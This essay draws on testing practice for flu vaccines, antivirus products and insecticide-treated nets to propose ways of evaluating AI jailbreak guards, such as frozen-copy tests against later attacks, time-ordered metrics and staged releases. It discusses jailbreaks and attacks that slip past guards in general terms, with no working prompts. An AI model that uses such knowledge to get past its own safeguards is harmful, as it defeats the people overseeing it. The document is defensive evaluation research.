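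The mild result of the 2025/26 mismatch shouldn't reassure AI developers much, because subclade K arose through random mutation, whereas attackers study a defence to find ways past it. Flu mutants that escape people's immunity also spread over months, in patients whom doctors can test, while attackers can send a method that works to thousands of people the same day.

Flu vaccines and AI defences differ most in how people measure the outcome. A flu test can detect flu in both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, and researchers always have unvaccinated patients to compare with. An AI developer has no equally reliable test for a successful jailbreak, and it usually puts every user behind the same guard, which leaves no unguarded group for comparison.

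Flu researchers are also more independent of the product's makers than people who test AI defences are. Public health agencies run many of the vaccine effectiveness studies and publish the results, whereas an AI developer typically builds the guard, chooses the benchmark, decides on the release and holds the only data on what happened afterwards. Flu researchers aren't completely separate from industry, since four of the nine advisers at WHO's February 2026 meeting declared industry funding or other links, which WHO judged not to be a conflict of interest.

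Even with these advantages, flu researchers are slow to gather evidence on how well their laboratory tests predict vaccine effectiveness. Nine European studies of one season give a more precise estimate of effectiveness in that season, but they all concern the same vaccine, so they add about one pair of laboratory and field results for each virus group. AI developers update more often and could collect such pairs much faster if they measured outcomes in real use.

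The case for skipping a new trial is also weaker for a guard. Changing a flu strain leaves the rest of the vaccine as it was, but retraining a guard on one new attack can change its decisions on any prompt. If a flu strain proves a poor choice, the seasonal studies will probably show it within months. A developer that ships an updated guard on laboratory scores alone also skips a new trial, but does so without that later check.

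## How are malware detectors and mosquito nets tested against changing threats?

Antivirus companies update their products much more often than vaccine makers do, and malware writers study those products before attacking them. Testers measure how well a product stops new malware by keeping an old copy and testing it on malware that first appeared later. This is called a retrospective test.

### Freezing a product

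In its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015*, the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives stopped updating 12 antivirus products on 3 March 2015. It then collected 1,463 samples of widespread malware that first appeared shortly after that date. The testers cut the products off from their vendors' online services, because the vendors would have blacklisted most of the samples before the test ended. When a product didn't recognise a file, the testers ran the malware to see whether the product would stop it in action.

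The products stopped between 47% and 99% of the samples. The laboratory had run the same test a year earlier with 1,200 samples, as reported in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014). Ten products were in both tests, and the table shows six of them.

| Product | Protection, 2014 | Protection, 2015 | False alarms, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98% | 99% | 9 |
| Kaspersky | 97% | 92% | 9 |
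| ESET | 90% | 86% | 1 |
| F-Secure | 88% | 93% | 19 |
| Emsisoft | 85% | 76% | 16 |
| Fortinet | 66% | 51% | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two years is 0.83 across all ten products (calculated here from the published counts), so a product that did well against one year's new malware tended to do well against the next year's. This is encouraging for AI developers because it suggests that a defence's ability to stop unfamiliar attacks can last. However, several of the products used Bitdefender's detection engine, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent products would provide. Both years' results also come from the laboratory, so they don't show whether customers using the higher-ranked products had fewer infections.

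Some scores depend heavily on how the testers count unclear cases. In 2015, Emsisoft's product blocked 777 samples and asked the user what to do about another 667. The laboratory gave half credit for those, giving the product a score of 76%. The score would have been 99% if users had always decided correctly and 53% if they had always decided wrongly.

Vendors objected that their customers normally use the online services. The laboratory replied that some products still missed a few of the samples weeks later, even with those services switched on. But the vendors had a point, because customers also benefit when a vendor reacts quickly to new malware, and a frozen test measures only how well a product works without that reaction.

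AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no retrospective tests after 2015. The laboratory's current real-world test includes the vendor's reaction. According to *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests*, the laboratory tests all products at the same time, mostly within minutes of discovering a sample, so that no vendor gets longer to respond than another. In the *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of 20 products received the highest award.

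The laboratory also lowers the awards of products with many false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* counts wrongly blocked websites as well as wrongly blocked files, since a product might make few mistakes with one and many with the other.

An AI developer could report the same three results for a guard: how well a frozen copy stops later attacks, how well the current version stops today's attacks, and how often it blocks harmless requests. If the frozen copy does poorly but the current version does well, the guard depends on quick updates.

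### Keeping the future out of the training data

Researchers have often tested malware classifiers without keeping the samples in date order. They mix samples from several years, train the classifier on nine tenths of them, test it on the rest, and repeat with a different tenth until they have tested it on every sample. The classifier may then train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014 in the same family. The training data will also include at least one sample from nearly every malware family.

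Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware, and retested published classifiers under three constraints:

- every app in the training data is older than every app in the test;
- the harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same months;
- the share of malware in the test matches the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

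The second constraint prevents a classifier from succeeding just by telling old apps from new ones, for example by which Android functions they use.

The malware classifier DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 when the researchers mixed apps from different years in the training and test sets, and 0.58 when they trained it on older apps and tested it on newer ones. Another classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. In some cases, the share of malware in the test set mattered even more. With the years in order, a version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 on the realistic test set and 0.96 on one that was 90% malware. A classifier that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that second set.

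To summarise how a classifier holds up over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate its score f for each of n months and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

AUT stands for "area under time", and a classifier that stayed perfect throughout would score 1. Suppose guard A blocks 98%, 90%, 70% and 50% of attacks in the first four months after its training, and guard B blocks 90%, 88%, 85% and 82%. A's AUT is 0.78 and B's is 0.86. A is the better choice for a developer that retrains its guard every month, and B is better for one that leaves it in place for four months. A would do better in a release-day test in both cases.

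The researchers found a similar reversal. A deep learning classifier had the highest AUT over two years, at 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. Judging by the best scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid looked like the strongest of the three, but it was the weakest. The usual tests had therefore ranked the classifiers in the wrong order as well as exaggerating how good they were.

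When the researchers retrained DREBIN every month on all new apps, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82, but this required 71,988 labels. Labelling only the 1% of apps the classifier was least certain about required 709 labels and raised the AUT to 0.71. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, the first method would take about 900 days of work and the second about nine. An AI developer could also label only the cases its guard is least certain about, but it would miss any new attack that its guard confidently classifies as harmless.

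An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining. One reason is that updating a detector can make it worse at detecting older malware. In *RETROFIT*, He, Lei and colleagues (2025) updated Android malware detectors with data from five successive years. With every existing method they tried, the F1 score on older malware fell below 0.8 within three years, although some of that malware was still in circulation.

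Sangfor keeps old training examples to limit how much its guard forgets when it is updated. He et al. point out that rules on storing and sharing samples often prevent security companies from doing this. Their method merges each updated model with the previous one, which improved retention of old knowledge by about a third on average over existing methods. An AI developer that has to delete its customers' conversations may need a similar method.

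### The cost of a fast update

Security companies usually release new versions of their software in stages and withdraw a version that causes trouble. They send out new detection data much more often, sometimes several times a day, and may check it less thoroughly.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection data to Windows computers around the world. The data made the company's software read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Many couldn't restart properly to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

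CrowdStrike already released its software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but neither protection applied to this kind of detection data, which went to everyone at once. An automated checker approved the file because it was built to expect 21 values from the software, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had worked because none needed the 21st value. CrowdStrike now releases detection data in stages too. If it had sent this file to 1% of the affected computers first and watched them for a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

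A developer that runs a guard on its own servers can reverse a bad update more easily, because it doesn't have to reach millions of crashed computers. But it may be tempted to make the same distinction, releasing software carefully but not new training data.

### Mosquito nets

The threat to insecticide-treated nets changes more slowly. Most nets contain a pyrethroid, a type of insecticide that mosquitoes in much of Africa have become resistant to. Manufacturers have responded by adding a second chemical. WHO evaluates new nets in three steps, each closer to real use and more expensive than the last.

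1. In the laboratory, technicians hold a few mosquitoes against the netting for three minutes. They count how many are knocked down after an hour and how many are dead after a day. WHO's guidelines have set a pass mark of 80% dead or 95% knocked down, which the net must still reach after 20 washes.
2. In an experimental hut trial, volunteers sleep under the nets in small huts that wild mosquitoes can enter but not easily leave. Researchers cut holes in the nets to imitate wear and move the sleepers from hut to hut, because some people attract more mosquitoes than others. Each morning they count the mosquitoes that have fed and those that have died.
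3. In a community trial, researchers randomly assign whole villages or groups of households to different nets and measure how much malaria people get over about two years.

They assign whole communities because a net that kills mosquitoes also protects the neighbours.

The first step isn't enough to judge chlorfenapyr, one of the added chemicals. A mosquito's enzymes have to convert it into its poisonous form, and it kills slowly, so it often looks weak in the three-minute test, which researchers designed for fast-acting pyrethroids. In hut trials, where mosquitoes are active all night, nets with chlorfenapyr killed far more resistant mosquitoes than ordinary nets did.

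A community trial in Tanzania, published in 2022, then confirmed the advantage. Jacklin Mosha and colleagues assigned 84 groups of households to four kinds of net and, after two years, tested a sample of children for malaria.

| Net | Children infected | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyrethroid only | 45.8% | – |
| With piperonyl butoxide | 40.7% | 0.99 (0.67–1.45) |
| With pyriproxyfen | 37.5% | 0.79 (0.54–1.17) |
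| With chlorfenapyr | 25.6% | 0.45 (0.30–0.67) |

Pyriproxyfen had also looked promising in earlier steps, because mosquitoes that survive contact with it produce fewer offspring. But the difference in malaria between pyriproxyfen nets and ordinary nets could have been due to chance. A second trial, in Benin, had similar results. Young children there had 1.03 cases of malaria a year with ordinary nets, 0.84 with pyriproxyfen nets and 0.56 with chlorfenapyr nets, and again only the chlorfenapyr result was clear. Pyriproxyfen probably helps a little. The evidence from mosquitoes was good for both chemicals, but it didn't show how much their effects on malaria would differ.

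WHO generally wants two community trials for the first net of a new class, meaning a net that works in a new way. Another manufacturer's net of the same class can skip this step and rely on laboratory tests and a hut trial that compares it with the first net. Similarly, regulators approve flu vaccines for new strains without a new efficacy trial. Under WHO's protocol for comparing nets, the newer net passes if the 95% confidence interval of its odds ratio for killing mosquitoes, relative to the first net, lies entirely above 0.7. If the first net kills 50% of mosquitoes, that limit corresponds to 41% for the newer one.

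### A time-frozen test for AI defences

An AI developer could adapt the retrospective test to its guard as follows:

1. On the day it finishes a version, it stores a copy of the guard with its threshold, the chat model and the surrounding software.
2. It keeps a dated list of attack families that outsiders first publish after that day. People who haven't seen any test results decide whether each attack is a new family or a variant.
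3. It checks that each attack works on the stored chat model without the guard.
4. It runs the stored guard and the version before it on these attacks, and on harmless requests from the same months.
5. It reports the results for new families and for variants separately, month by month.

If the developer has kept old versions of its guard, it doesn't have to wait months for the first results. It can test a version stored last January against every attack published since then. It can also check whether the frozen test ranks the old versions in the same order as its benchmark did before release. This checks the benchmark directly, although on published attacks rather than in real use.

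Testing new families separately from variants is important because a detector that catches variants can still miss new families. Piet and colleagues tried their weekly retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its data. The detector had caught nearly all the jailbreaks in the main test, but of the automated attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A time-ordered test containing only later versions of familiar jailbreaks would not have revealed this weakness.

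The number of new families limits how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose 12 appear in a year and guard B does better than guard A on nine of them. If the guards were equally good, B would do at least that well by chance 7% of the time. Ten out of 12 would be fairly convincing, since that would happen by chance only 2% of the time.

The test is biased against a guard that was in use when the attacks appeared, because attackers will have designed some of those attacks to beat it. The developer can reduce this bias by comparing versions it had already withdrawn, or by using attacks that people first developed against other companies' systems.

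### New mechanisms and new training data

WHO's distinction between a new class of net and another net of the same class suggests a rule for guards. A developer that retrains a guard on new examples without changing its design could rely on laboratory tests that compare the new version with the old one. If the developer changes how the guard works, for instance by replacing a text classifier with a probe, it should also need evidence from people attacking the complete product, which is roughly equivalent to a hut trial. For a guard against the most severe misuse, the developer could then release the new design to randomly chosen accounts and compare confirmed misuse on those accounts with confirmed misuse on accounts that still have the old design.

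Anthropic in effect took the second step by paying people to attack each of its four guard designs. Developers' publications rarely, if ever, include the third step.

WHO's margin, an odds ratio of 0.7, would be too loose for an effective guard. If the old version blocks 95% of attacks, a new version could pass while blocking only 93%, which would raise the attack success rate from 5% to 7%. A developer would do better to limit the attack success rate directly and set a second limit on false alarms.

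The rule also shouldn't exempt new training data from a staged release. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine update, the kind that seems to need less checking. A retrained guard may need less evidence that its basic method works, but a mistake in the new data can still make it block thousands of harmless requests within minutes.

### Obstacles

Few collections of jailbreaks have reliable dates. Piet and colleagues had to reconstruct a dated collection from 188 archived copies of a website where people voted on jailbreaks. They treated the day a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it appeared, although people had been using it before that. They could use only about a third of the 2,674 dated prompts that another collection had labelled as jailbreaks. A shared register where researchers recorded the date and family of each new attack would help, though it should restrict access to the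 working prompts.

Outside testers also can't prevent updates to a guard that runs on the developer's servers. AV-Comparatives could install an antivirus program and disconnect it from the internet, but an outsider who tests a chat service in January and again in June may be testing two different systems without knowing it. To solve this, developers would have to keep old versions available to approved testers for perhaps a year. This would take some computing power, and developers would need to prevent anyone from using the old versions to practise attacks on the current one.

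Malware is also easier to label than a chat model's answer. Pendlebury and colleagues used the verdicts of dozens of antivirus products, counting an app as malware if at least four flagged it and as harmless if none did. They cite evidence that such verdicts stabilise after about a year. They still left out apps flagged by one to three products, which made up about 13% of the collection they drew from. A guard makes many of its mistakes on similarly ambiguous requests, so a test that left them out would overstate the guard's accuracy.

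In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw a more pessimistic lesson from computer security. They compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks the defender has never seen. Because attacks on language models take far fewer resources to develop than defences, they expect attackers to keep winning as long as developers patch one technique at a time. They note that one simple phrase worked against OpenAI's models for 22 months. They want developers to design models to be safe from the start, much as some programming languages prevent a whole class of memory errors.

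Their argument is an analogy, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can have an equally firm barrier between instructions and other text. A time-frozen test could help to check it. If a principled design removes a class of weaknesses, its protection against later attacks should fall much more slowly than that of a guard trained on examples.

The count of malaria cases would be the hardest part of the net trials to copy for AI defences. Researchers can test every child in a sample, whether or not a net failed, and blood tests give comparable results in every village. Many successful jailbreaks, however, go unnoticed. Random assignment would also be harder because jailbreaks spread easily between users of different guards, while mosquitoes mostly stay near the village where they hatched.
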